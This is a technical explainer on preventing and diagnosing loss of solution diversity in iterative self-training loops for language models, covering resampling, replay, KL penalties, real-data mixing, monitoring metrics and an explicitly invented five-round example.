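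The usual way to build such a step is the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The algorithm proposes a replacement y′ for the current answer y and accepts it with probability

min(1, [π(y′) · q(y | y′)] / [π(y) · q(y′ | y)])

Here π is the target and q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the current answer is y. After a rejection, the particle stays at y.

Suppose the target gives pairing a probability of 2/3 and the n² rule 1/3, but resampling has left 12 copies of a pairing answer. The proposal always switches to the other method, so the q terms cancel. The algorithm accepts a switch from pairing to the n² rule with probability (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5, and it always accepts the reverse. After one step, an average of six answers use each method. After two steps, an average of nine use pairing and three use the n² rule. The averages soon settle at eight and four, which match the target's proportions,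 and stay there because an average of four answers then switch in each direction at every step.

The q terms matter when the proposals favour one method. Suppose every proposal comes from a model that uses pairing 90% of the time. Under the full acceptance rule, the algorithm accepts every switch to the n² rule but only 22% of the switches back to pairing, and the population still settles at 2/3 pairing. Without the q terms, it would settle at 95% pairing. If the algorithm accepted every proposal, the population would settle at 90%, the model's rate.

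### Moves in a language-model decoder

*Sampling for Quality* describes a decoder that uses such moves. The decoder extends 16 partial answers in blocks of 64 tokens for code and 512 for mathematics and science, and resamples them when ESS falls below a threshold. It then tries twice in a row to replace the final block of each low-reward duplicate, accepting or rejecting each proposed block. Because the answers are unfinished, it also generates two continuations of each candidate to estimate the reward still to come, a technique called lookahead.

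The table compares this decoder with one that only weights and resamples. Each cell gives the percent accuracy without the moves and lookahead, then with them.

| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 → 79.0 | 78.7 → 87.8 | 32.3 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.6 → 78.2 | 75.0 → 85.4 | 38.4 → 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 51.6 → 60.4 | 62.8 → 78.1 | 38.8 → 42.4 |

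The simpler decoder lacks both features, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Accuracy alone also does not show whether the answers became more varied. The moves are also inexact in Gilks and Berzuini's sense, because they use a different target from the weighting step and because only low-reward duplicates move, so an answer can leave the low-reward group but never return to it.

### An exact move for a training loop

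A developer could apply moves to the selected answers before the refit. One possible target, stated by Kruszewski and colleagues, is the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers. With this target, if the base model writes the replacement from scratch, its probabilities appear in both π and q and cancel, so the rule reduces to accepting the replacement if it is correct. They also cancel if the developer keeps the first k tokens of an answer, with k fixed in advance, and lets the base model rewrite the rest. But most answers commit to a method early, so rewriting the end would mainly change the wording.

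If the current model writes the replacement instead, the probabilities don't cancel. The developer would need ratios of whole-answer probabilities, which vary so much over hundreds of tokens that the rule would reject most proposals. Exact moves therefore require the base model to write the replacements, and if it solves a problem 5% of the time, each replacement takes about 20 attempts. The developer should also choose the answers to replace at random, because replacing only the common kinds would change the target. This argument is mathematical, and none of the experiments below tests it.

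The closest evidence on rewriting by a language model comes from *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026), which uses ten particles, each a rule in plain English for predicting a label. A language model revises the rules after seeing their errors, and the algorithm accepts or rejects each revision according to how well it fits the data. On a task where the label depends on whether the digits add up to an even number, accuracy was 97.2% with this check and 75.0% when the algorithm accepted every revision. On an easier task, the check made no clear difference. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* leaves out the q terms because the probability of a given revision could not be computed, so even the version with rejections only approximates its target.

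### What the training-loop remedies can do

The common remedies skip the accept-or-reject step. They differ in whether they can restore a lost method and in how they affect the target.

| Remedy | Can it bring back a lost method? | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of earlier rounds | Yes, if a saved answer uses it | Mixes in earlier models' answers |
| Refitting from the base model | Partly, if the refit is incomplete | None if the refit is exact |
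| Weight interpolation | Yes, if the older checkpoint still has it | Hard to specify |
| Higher sampling temperature | Only if the model still gives it some probability | Makes common and rare methods more equal |
| Paraphrase by a model | No, it mostly changes wording | Moves toward the paraphraser's style |
| KL penalty | Slowly, up to its share in the reference model | Leaves some probability on wrong answers |
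| Fresh real data | Yes, if the data include it | Moves toward the data |
| Gentler selection | No | Weakens the reward's influence, unless it only reduces chance |

### Replay of earlier rounds

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the third version of Meta's chat model, trained only on answers sampled from the second, became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Later versions also trained on top-scoring answers from all earlier rounds. The paper says this solved the problem but gives no figures. This evidence concerns a lost skill, and a training loop could lose alternative methods of doing a task without becoming visibly worse at it.

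Replay protects a method less as the pool of saved answers grows. If a method made up 10% of the first round's answers and none since, it makes up 2% of a pool of five equal rounds and 1% of a pool of ten. Choosing the saved answers by reward weakens the protection further if older answers tend to score lower. A developer who wants to protect a particular method should reserve a fixed number of places for it.

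Gilestro used such a fixed allocation in an experiment where small language models learned a new skill in each of six generations. Every training set had 300 examples of the new skill and 150 of earlier ones. In lineages that were not required to merge with other models, accuracy on the first skill rose from 0.85 to 0.88 over the run. The replayed examples were real data and there was no reward filter, so the result is encouraging but indirect evidence for replaying a model's own answers.

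Some production pipelines also use replay. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes four rounds in which the team tested the latest RL-trained model on new, difficult prompts and added its correct answers to the data for the next fine-tuning. Filters removed endless repetition and overlong reasoning. The model improved in every round, but this does not show how the variety of its answers changed.

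### Refitting from the base model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes fine-tuning the starting checkpoint as the standard final step of rejection sampling. In a repeated loop, this means fine-tuning the base model each round on answers generated by the latest model.

The choice of starting model for each round can matter because real refits are incomplete; with an exact refit, it would make no difference. Suppose each refitted model is a blend of 20% its starting model and 80% the distribution of selected answers, and a method with a 10% share in the base model never appears among the selected answers. The method keeps a 2% share if every round starts from the base model, but its share falls to 2%, then 0.4%, then 0.08% if every round continues from the last model.

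In ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the base model afresh in each iteration. The final PaLM 2-L model had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k they tested, usually with the largest gap at k = 1. With majority voting over 64 answers, accuracy on MATH rose from 44.0% to 48.8%. A loop that restarts from the base model can therefore keep its coverage, but it is unclear whether the restarts preserved it, because the direct comparison with continued training measured accuracy on two coding benchmarks, not pass@k or diversity.

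In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on solutions in three recognisable formats, two using code and one using ordinary language, so they could directly track which kinds of answer the models gave. Under PPO, a model with 150 million parameters switched almost entirely to one format within the first pass over the training problems, and pass@64 declined toward the end of training. Expert iteration, which sampled 64 answers per problem and fine-tuned the base model afresh each round, shifted the model only mildly toward one format, but its accuracy was consistently lower than PPO's.

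*Echo Chamber* tentatively attributes both results to the base refits. That fits the blend above, where the starting model protects rare methods but also limits learning. But PPO and expert iteration differ in many other ways, so a fair test would run expert iteration with and without base refits and compare the formats at equal accuracy.

A developer could also sample every round from the base model, which would stop selection from compounding, but *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that sampling from the latest model is far more efficient. When combining the loop with methods against forgetting, the paper collects best-of-32 answers throughout an iterative run and then fine-tunes the starting checkpoint on them. This combines replay with a base refit and needs only one final round of training.

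### Averaging old and new weights

Weight interpolation averages the parameters of two checkpoints. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B for ten passes over a fixed set of mathematics solutions. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. Near the end, Gemma put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each GSM8K problem. The team then averaged the latest weights equally with those from the end of the first pass:

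new weights = ½ · early weights + ½ · late weights

Averaging checkpoints restored most of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1. On MATH500, choosing among many answers by vote or with a reward model gave results 5 to 7% better with the averaged model than with the late checkpoint alone. Further training with GRPO also improved accuracy more steadily when it started from the averaged model than from the late checkpoint.

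Interpolation can recover a lost method because the early weights still contain it. However, this experiment used a fixed training set, and averaging in every round of a loop may behave differently. In Gilestro's six-generation experiment, models merged in every generation with their own ancestor from three generations back finished with an average accuracy of 0.66, compared with about 0.80 for models that never merged. The ancestors lacked the three most recent skills, so averaging probably diluted those skills. Models in a filtering loop practise the same task throughout, so averaging might harm them less, but it is safer to test an averaged checkpoint on held-out problems and keep it only if it helps.

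A network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, so averaging weights doesn't average the output distributions. The developer therefore can't calculate in advance how often the averaged model will use each method, and has to measure it.

### Temperature and paraphrase

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales. If one token decides the method and the model chooses pairing 99.9% of the time, a temperature of 1.5 increases the alternative's share from 0.1% to about 1%. The chance of seeing the alternative at least once in 64 answers rises from 6% to 47%. The higher temperature also affects every other token, so more answers contain mistakes.

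Dang and colleagues explain this trade-off with an upper limit on average pass@k:

pass@k ≤ 1 − [(average error rate)² + variance of the error rate across problems]^(k/2)

A high variance means that the model nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails others. Raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the variance but increased the average error, while interpolation reduced both. Ordinary fine-tuning did not reach the pass@k of the final interpolated model at any of the four temperatures tested, from 0.7 to 1.6. The limit on pass@k can be loose. For a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, the limit is 0.94 at k = 8, but the true value is 0.5.

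In a training loop, raising the temperature mainly increases the number of rejected samples, because the check removes most of the additional mistakes before the refit. But temperature also changes how often the model uses each method, and a faithful refit copies the new proportions. Suppose the model splits 90 to 10 between two methods. Sampling at 1.5 changes this to 81 to 19 in one round, even if the original split was the desired one. Temperatures below 1 have the opposite effect. ReST-EM sampled at 0.7, which would change the same split to 96 to 4 after one round and 99 to 1 after two. A developer who samples below 1 should therefore rule out temperature as the cause before blaming the reward or drift.

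Paraphrasing selected answers with a model produces more distinct texts, but a faithful paraphrase keeps the original method. It may reduce the repetition of stock phrases, but it could replace them with the paraphraser's own. Rephrasing the questions did not prevent collapse in an experiment by Dang and colleagues, who used rephrased GSM8K and MATH problems throughout. They did not run a comparison on the original wording. If a developer instead asks the model to solve the problem by a different method, the verifier has to check the new answer, and a judge has to confirm that the method is different.

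### A KL penalty

A KL penalty subtracts β times the current model's divergence from a reference model from the reward. The ideal result has a simple form:

target ∝ reference probability · exp(reward / β)

With a pass/fail reward, correct methods keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the reference model. Wrong answers keep some probability, though often very little. If the reference model is right half the time and β = 0.2, the target is right 99.3% of the time.

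Dang and colleagues studied a simple choice among several equally good strategies and one bad one. They proved that without a KL penalty toward the initial model, GRPO and Reinforce eventually settle on a single good strategy. They also proved that with the penalty, Reinforce ends with the good strategies in their initial proportions. A KL penalty can therefore preserve the reference model's variety but never add to it.

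It also acts too slowly to rescue a method that has almost gone. In a model with one adjustable score per method, the penalty changes each score in proportion to

p · [KL − log(p / p₀)]

where p is the method's current probability and p₀ is its probability under the reference model. If two methods were equally common at first, the upward pull on one that has fallen to 0.1% is nearly 30 times weaker than when it was at 10%. The penalty should therefore be in place from the first round. The developer should also keep the base model as the reference, because a reference that is updated every round narrows with the model and only slows the loss.

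In the PPO experiments from *Echo Chamber*, making the penalty ten times stronger preserved some answers in ordinary language, although the model still strongly preferred one format. Pass@1 was similar and pass@64 stayed stable. Fine-tuning on selected answers normally has no such penalty. These results show what adding one might do, but the right strength would need a separate test.

### Why a few real examples go a long way

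Real data can restore methods that no checkpoint or saved answer still contains. Gilestro studied how much is needed under drift alone, with a learner that copies its training data exactly. Each round trains on n samples from the previous model and m fresh samples from a fixed source. Heterozygosity, the chance that two random answers are of different kinds, then settles at

H = H* · m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

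where H* is the heterozygosity of the source. When n is much larger than m, this is close to H* · 2m/(2m + 1), which does not depend on n.

Tracing two training examples back through the rounds shows why. In each round, the chance that they have the same parent is about 1/n, and the chance that one of them is a real example is about 2m/n. Increasing n reduces both chances by the same factor, so the chance of reaching a real example before a shared parent is 2m/(2m + 1) for any n.

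| Fresh real examples per round (m) | Heterozygosity kept, for large n | Chance that they include a method with a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 1% |
| 10 | 95% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 63% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 95% |

The last column shows why rare methods need far more data. Heterozygosity depends mainly on the common kinds of answer, and even one or two real examples are likely to be of a common kind. A method with share p appears among m examples with probability of about 1 − exp(−mp), which is only 63% when m = 1/p. A method found in one real example in 10,000 therefore needs about 10,000 real examples per round to have a 63% chance of appearing. Even then, a single copy can be lost when the next model generates its answers.

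Choosing relevant examples reduces the amount of real data needed. In a simulation with ten topics, real data aimed at one topic preserved about half of its rare items, while the same amount spread over all topics preserved 7%. Methods specific to a single problem are an extreme case, since ten examples about other problems do little to protect them. Real networks may also need more real data than a model that copies its training data exactly. Gilestro's image generator, which concentrated on common kinds of digit, needed about 10% real data to keep all thirty kinds, twice the share that kept 95% of the diversity in the simulation.

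When diversity is lost through drift, where no method has an advantage, the number of real examples matters more than their share of the training set. When the reward removes a method completely, the share matters. Ten real examples then protect that method 100 times less in a training set of 20,000 than in one of 200. A developer should therefore identify the cause of the loss before deciding how much real data to include.

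Finally, the reference source has to stay fixed. In the simulation, when a population's own collapsed output replaced the original reference, the lost items never returned. Refreshing a reference set with the current model's answers could have the same result.

### Smaller n and fewer rounds

Production loops can select very strongly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes sampling multiple answers per prompt, typically 10 to 30, and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. If the refits were exact, two rounds of this would be equivalent to keeping the best of 100 to 900 answers.

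Lowering n reduces this pressure only if the number of rounds does not rise to compensate. Five rounds of best-of-2 amount to one round of best-of-32, with a divergence of 2.50 nats, compared with 5.93 nats for five rounds of best-of-4. Six rounds of best-of-2 apply the same total selection as three rounds of best-of-4, equivalent to best-of-64, but with twice as many opportunities for drift.

Stopping early may reduce accuracy only slightly. Singh and colleagues compared repeated rounds on MATH with a single round that used three times as many samples per problem. The single round reached 40.3%, while two and three ordinary rounds reached 41.0% and 41.9%. On the APPS coding problems, a second round lowered test accuracy. One large round may be better for a developer who values variety, since it reduces drift and avoids repeated selection.

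### Setting the reward temperature by ESS

Best-of-n keeps only the highest-reward answer, however small its lead. A softer rule gives each answer a weight proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is its reward and τ is a reward temperature, separate from the sampling temperature. A large τ makes the weights nearly equal, and a small τ gives almost all the weight to the highest-reward answer.

A developer can set τ by choosing a target ESS. *Tempered Sequential Monte Carlo for Trajectory and Policy Optimization with Differentiable Dynamics* (Yang, 2026) does this to control simulated physical systems. At each step, the algorithm searches for the change in temperature that brings ESS to a chosen fraction of the number of particles, 0.9 in one example. Suppose four answers have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the target ESS is 3. A search gives τ = 1.84 and weights of 0.47, 0.28, 0.16 and 0.09, whereas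 best-of-4 would put all the weight on the first answer.

If the four rewards were 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the same ESS target would give τ = 0.0184 and the same weights, so a training loop would select on differences that may be pure noise. The developer should treat the target as a minimum ESS and set a minimum τ as well. The loop also needs a stopping point, because it can continue indefinitely, while Yang's algorithm stops at a target fixed in advance. Weights multiply from round to round, so four rounds at τ = 4 have the same total effect as one at τ = 1. The developer can therefore add up 1/τ over the rounds and stop at a fixed total.

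### Caps on each method

Singh and colleagues kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, out of 32 samples for MATH and 64 for APPS. This stops easy problems from dominating the training set but doesn't balance the methods within a problem. Capping the number of solutions per method brings them closer to balance. If 40 of 50 accepted answers use pairing and 10 use the n² rule, a cap of 20 per method changes the proportions from 80:20 to 67:33. If the model is then refit to match those proportions exactly, applying the same cap to its next 50 accepted answers would bring them to about 54:46.

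A cap therefore pushes methods toward equal shares even when the base model did not use them equally. It cannot restore a method with no accepted answers, and it gives more influence to rare solutions that reach the right number by faulty reasoning. It also makes training depend indirectly on the judge that labels the methods, as does a selection rule like DIVE's, which favors varied answers. A separate judge should then do the monitoring, as with a diversity reward.

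The strictest cap keeps only one answer per prompt. This saves computation but makes each round depend more on chance than a looser cap would. The textbook mentions this option and notes that such choices usually depend on experiments.

### Chopthin and lower-variance selection

Some selection noise is avoidable without weakening the reward. One way is Chopthin, the resampling algorithm that preserved more lineages during decoding. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, describe its rule. For N particles and a maximum weight ratio η, here 5.83, the algorithm finds a threshold a and treats each weight w as follows:

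- If w is below a, the particle survives with probability w/a, and a survivor's weight rises to a.
- If w is between a and ηa/2, the particle stays as it is.
- If w is ηa/2 or more, the particle splits into an average of 2w/(ηa) copies that share its weight.

The threshold makes the expected number of particles equal to N, and a final adjustment makes the actual number and the total weight exact.

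For the four guesses at the boat's position, with weights of 0.5 (A), 0.3 (B), 0.15 (C) and 0.05 (D), Chopthin's threshold is 0.111. It always keeps B and C unchanged. It keeps D with probability 0.45 and splits A in two whenever it drops D. Ordinary multinomial resampling would keep D only 19% of the time and lose C 52% of the time. Chopthin keeps more of the particles without changing the expected weight of each one, so it doesn't change the target.

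Ahmadi and colleagues compared Chopthin with systematic resampling, already a low-variance method, in decoders with 32 particles. Across three models and five benchmarks, Chopthin raised coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) in 13 of 15 cases, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in one. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, Chopthin kept an average of 15.2 distinct answers, compared with 13.0 for systematic resampling. The average was still 15.2 when they used Chopthin to choose the survivors but then made all weights equal, so the choice of survivors explains the additional variety. Keeping the unequal weights added another 1.2 percentage points of coverage.

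The equivalent in a training loop is to keep more of the scored answers and weight them unequally in the fine-tuning loss. With a pool of eight and n = 4, a developer could train on the top five answers with weights of 35, 20, 10, 4 and 1 out of 70, instead of drawing one winner from a random group of four. The expected training distribution is the same, but the loop no longer discards a good answer that happened to be grouped with a better one. If five examples per prompt are too many, Chopthin can reduce the number while keeping the expected weights.

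This removes only the randomness in selection, so a rare method can still be missing from the pool before selection. Under a pass/fail check, Chopthin would change nothing, so the developer can reduce drift only by collecting more accepted answers per prompt or by adding examples from another source.

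## A monitoring procedure with a worked example

Repairs work best before a method has disappeared, so a developer needs measurements that reveal diversity loss early and help identify its cause. Two published systems already adjust training based on measurements taken while it runs.

### B-STaR's balance score

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STAR*, describe a rejection-sampling loop that chooses a new sampling temperature and reward threshold every round. The choice depends on a balance score for each prompt:

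balance score = min(n′/n*, 1) · n′/n

Here n is the number of selected answers, n′ is the number of different correct answers among them, and n* is the number of correct answers wanted per prompt. In the mathematics runs, n* was 6. Two selected answers that are both correct and different score 2/6 = 0.33. Sixty-four selected answers with 16 different correct ones score 16/64 = 0.25. Ten selected answers with eight different correct ones score 8/10 = 0.8.

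Before each round, the program tries eight temperatures and 21 thresholds on 600 prompts and uses the pair with the highest average score. An answer's reward is a score between −1 and 1 from a model that grades the individual steps, plus 1 if the final result is correct. Wrong answers whose steps score well can therefore pass the threshold, so n′/n can be below 1.

Over nine rounds with Mistral-7B, the chosen temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.1 and the average balance score from 0.47 to 0.68. Accuracy on MATH reached 27.8%, compared with 23.2% for the same loop with fixed settings, and pass@32 reached 67.2%, compared with 62.6%. The schedule mattered more than the final values, since accuracy was 18.2% when Zeng and colleagues used the final round's settings throughout. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gain on MATH was smaller, from 27.8% to 29.2%.

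The balance score does not measure which methods the solutions use. Under a pass/fail check, n′/n is always 1, so the score shows only whether each prompt has enough different correct answers. Six reworded pairing solutions to the odd-numbers problem score 1, the same as six solutions that use three methods. The score also involves no comparison with the base model, so it can rise while methods disappear.

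Zeng and colleagues separately tracked the share of distinct equations. It fell sharply in a loop with fixed settings and only the answer key as a filter. Adding the step-grading model stopped the decline. In the main comparison, the answer-key loop ended with a pass@32 of 57.2% on MATH, below the 60.8% from ordinary fine-tuning on the original solutions. With 500 test problems, this gap could be due to chance, but it is a reason to measure coverage even when the check is reliable.

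If the program draws all 64 answers at every temperature, the search takes 307,200 generations, about 42% of the 736,000 in the round itself, though Zeng and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible.

### Entrocraft's control of entropy

Entrocraft, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, keeps average token entropy within a chosen range during RL. It uses each answer's advantage A, which is positive if the answer scored better than the other answers to the same prompt and negative if it scored worse. Li and colleagues prove that, for small updates, reinforcing an answer the model already considers likely lowers entropy, and discouraging such an answer raises it. The filter follows from this result:

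keep an answer if m · A ≥ 0

where m is 1 if entropy is above the range, −1 if it is below, and 0 otherwise. When entropy is too low, the model trains only on answers with a zero or negative advantage.

The best schedule lowered the range steadily from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2. After 400,000 training samples, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 79.9% on MATH-500, compared with 76.6% for GRPO alone. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it reached 16.2%, compared with 9.4% for GRPO alone. The abstract gives a 50% improvement in pass@k, but the improvement in the main results is much smaller, with pass@32 on the 2025 AIME rising from 40.0% to 46.7%, or from 12 problems to 14.

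A fixed entropy target became unstable after about 200,000 samples. The improved model gave so few wrong answers that the steps meant to raise entropy had little to train on. A loop that trains only on accepted answers has this problem from the start, because it never uses wrong answers to lower their probability. The same theory predicts that most updates in such a loop lower entropy, so a falling entropy curve is normal. Entrocraft's filter can't be used in this kind of loop unless the loop also trains on some rejected answers.

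### Tests of early warnings

There seems to be no published test of a diversity alarm in repeated best-of-n or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from RL, where "collapse" usually means a sudden loss of accuracy.

Wang (2026) reports the most careful test in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Wang trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks, with an extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. In some runs, the agents learned to predict perfectly but stopped completing tasks. Wang's alarm required a decline in entropy, prediction accuracy of at least 95%, and episodes lasting at least 95% of the maximum length, all at the same time. Wang chose the thresholds using four collapsed runs, then kept them fixed. The alarm detected all three collapses in the held-out runs, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy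 runs.

These results are encouraging but come from very few runs. At one-sided 95% limits, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% (given three detections out of three) and the true false-alarm rate as high as 36% (given one false alarm in eleven). The warnings also gave little lead time. A lead of 73 steps would fit inside one 500-step round of B-STaR, so a similar rule would have to run during the refit as well as between rounds.

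Monitoring entropy alone can produce false alarms and miss collapses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, treats a steady fall in entropy from about 0.4 toward values below 0.05 as a sign of impending collapse. But in one of Wang's successful runs, entropy fell to 0.04 shortly before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. In the collapsed runs, entropy later recovered to between 0.39 and 0.52 while the agents still completed no tasks.

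Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, propose a measure closer to solution methods. For each of G answers to a prompt, v is the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the raw scores behind the model's token probabilities. The index is

MEI = ‖Σ v‖² / Σ ‖v‖²

The index is 1 when the vectors are unrelated on average and G when they are identical. Huang and colleagues set the alarm at 1.013, three standard deviations above the index's usual level in two models before RL. The index crossed this threshold early in training, well before accuracy collapsed. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, their theory allows strategies to concentrate without a collapse in accuracy, so an alarm there could correctly indicate a loss of strategies but falsely predict a collapse.

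Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, compared warning methods on financial markets and a simulated film recommender. To qualify, a method had to raise alarms in 3% to 7% of healthy cases, and none qualified on either data set. Mullett left testing the methods on language-model training to later work. These results suggest that a plausible collapse signal may not make a usable alarm.

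### A proposed procedure

The following procedure is a proposal built from this evidence and the measures in earlier sections. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Before training, choose 200 prompts that the loop will never train on. Include different subjects and difficulties, and favour problems with several workable methods. Draw 64 base-model answers to each and store them.
2. Use the base-model answers to calculate how much the reward should narrow the model. Set the sampling temperature, the alarm lines and the minimum share for each protected method, and keep them fixed.
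3. In every round, log the acceptance rate, effective sample size (ESS) and method shares for the training prompts. The loop has already generated these answers.
4. Draw 32 new answers to each held-out prompt. Calculate pass@k for several values of k, and measure the diversity of methods among an equal number of correct answers per prompt.
5. Compare the results with the expected narrowing and with the loss that drift would cause.
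6. If a measure crosses its line, repeat the measurement with fresh samples. If the change persists, pause the loop and test for causes.
7. Apply a repair that fits the cause, starting from a checkpoint saved before the loss.

With 200 prompts and 32 answers each, step 4 takes 6,400 generations per round. A training round with 7,000 prompts and 16 answers each takes 112,000, so monitoring adds about 6% to the number of generations. The stored base-model answers take a further 12,800 generations, but only need to be generated once. At the price Lee and colleagues paid for clustering, a judge would cost at most about $9 per round for the held-out prompts, and about as much again for a sample of 200 training prompts.

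The developer should keep a checkpoint from every round, and preferably several from each refit. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained by offline RL, performed best after four passes over fixed data and solved nothing by the seventh. In Wang's experiments, further training never rescued a collapsed model. The developer can return to an earlier checkpoint instead, but repeating the round with the same settings would probably cause the same loss of diversity.

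### A five-round run

The numbers in this example are invented. A model trains for five rounds on 7,000 mathematics problems. In each round, it generates 16 answers per problem, and an answer key determines which are accepted. Up to eight accepted answers per problem, chosen at random, go into the training set. A judge labels the solution methods used in answers to 200 training problems with at least eight accepted answers each, and to the 120 held-out problems with at least eight correct answers in every round.

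At the start, heterozygosity among correct answers (the chance that two of them use different methods) is 0.75, as it would be with four equally common methods. The fixed pass/fail check should not change this figure, but drift would lower it on the training problems. With eight examples per problem and exact copying, the expected value after five rounds is 0.75 × (7/8)⁵, or about 0.38.

| Rounds completed | ESS per training problem | Pass@32, held-out | Heterozygosity, training problems | Drift prediction, training problems | Heterozygosity, held-out problems |
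|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 86% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 87% | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 87% | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 86% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 9.8 | 84% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 81% | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

ESS here is the average number of accepted answers per training problem, counted before applying the limit of eight. It rises throughout because more answers pass. Pass@32 hardly changes for three rounds.

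The first clear warning is the drop in held-out heterozygosity. Suppose that heterozygosity rarely differs by more than 0.04 between random halves of the stored base-model answers. The fall to 0.73 after round one is then unremarkable, but the fall to 0.68 after round two is large enough to justify a second measurement.

Looking only at the training problems would be misleading, because their heterozygosity after round three is 0.51, almost exactly what drift predicts. Heterozygosity also fell on the held-out problems, which can only have happened through the shared weights, so drift within each problem is not the whole explanation. The final held-out value of 0.38 matches the drift prediction only by coincidence.

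### Telling the causes apart

Other causes would produce different readings after five rounds. In the row for verifier error, a model judge replaces the answer key, and heterozygosity is computed only over answers that a more trusted check confirms are correct.

| Main cause | Accepted answers | Correct by a trusted check | Pass@32, held-out | Heterozygosity, training problems | Heterozygosity, held-out problems |
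|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended narrowing | 63% | 63% | 88% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Drift | 63% | 63% | 86% | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Verifier error | 72% | 47% | 74% | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Learner bias | 63% | 63% | 81% | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The reading for intended narrowing assumes a pass/fail check. With a graded reward, the developer should compare each method's observed share with its predicted share. In the earlier best-of-4 example, one method's share should rise from 50% to 74% in three rounds, which would lower heterozygosity from 0.50 to 0.38. A fall of that size would not justify an alarm unless the developer had decided to protect the other method.

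Real runs often have several causes at once, and the readings will be less distinct. Four tests can then help.

| Main cause | More accepted answers per problem | Better verifier | Refit on unfiltered answers | Another random seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended narrowing | No change | No change | Narrowing stops | Same methods shrink |
| Drift | Loss slows | No change | Loss continues | Different methods shrink |
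| Verifier error | Little change | Loss slows or changes direction | Loss from the verifier stops | Mostly the same methods shrink |
| Learner bias | Little change | No change | Loss continues | Usually the same methods shrink |

The developer can test for drift by accepting more answers per problem. The amount of training should stay the same, because a model that trains for longer may change more. For example, the developer can replace eight answers to each of 7,000 problems with 32 answers to each of 1,750 problems, which keeps the total at 56,000 examples. If drift is the cause, the expected diversity loss per round on the trained problems falls from 12.5% to 3.1%.

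To check whether a better verifier is needed, the developer can have a stronger judge or a person re-examine 200 accepted and 200 rejected answers from the log before running another refit. If 30 of the accepted answers turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate among accepted answers is 15%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The developer should also compare error rates between methods, since a judge can be fairly accurate overall and still reject most correct answers that use a rare method.

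The re-examination should start early. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) studies RL in which a majority vote among the model's own answers supplies the reward. It defines collapse as the point where the accuracy of these rewards falls below 1%. Models that took longer to collapse also gained more from RL with true answers. Time to collapse is therefore useful for comparing models, but waiting until accuracy falls below 1% is far too late to protect a training run.

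The developer refits the model on unfiltered answers, drawing the same number of logged answers per problem at random, including wrong ones, and fine-tuning with the usual settings. On average, an exact learner would reproduce the current model. If the same methods still become more common on most problems, the fine-tuning itself is favouring them.

The closest published example is Mitchell's run with random selection, which became repetitive even though no filter favoured repetition. The run used only 40 training documents per generation, so drift may also have contributed. A developer can reduce this ambiguity by looking at problems outside the training set.

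The developer should repeat the run with another random seed and compare which method gained on each problem, not only the averages. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports similar performance in four ten-round runs of a small model that differed only in their seeds. It measured performance by perplexity (how poorly a model predicts a text), which would not show whether the runs had lost the same kinds of output. Seeds can matter a great deal, however. When Wang trained an 8-billion-parameter agent three times with one recipe, two runs ended with no successes and the third completed 85% of its tasks.

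In the invented run, the developer returns to the checkpoint from round two and repeats round three in several ways. The original round lowered held-out heterozygosity from 0.68 to 0.59. Refitting on unfiltered answers lowers it to 0.60, and using a second seed lowers it to 0.58, with the same method gaining on most problems. When the developer uses 32 accepted answers per problem, heterozygosity on the training problems ends at 0.53, compared with 0.51 in the original round and the 0.60 that exact copying would have given.

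These results point to learner bias, so the next thing to try is a lower learning rate or fewer passes, again from the round-two checkpoint. Collecting more answers would use more compute and help little. Before continuing, the developer should also check whether any protected method has already fallen below its minimum share and needs examples from the stored base-model answers.

### Setting alarm lines

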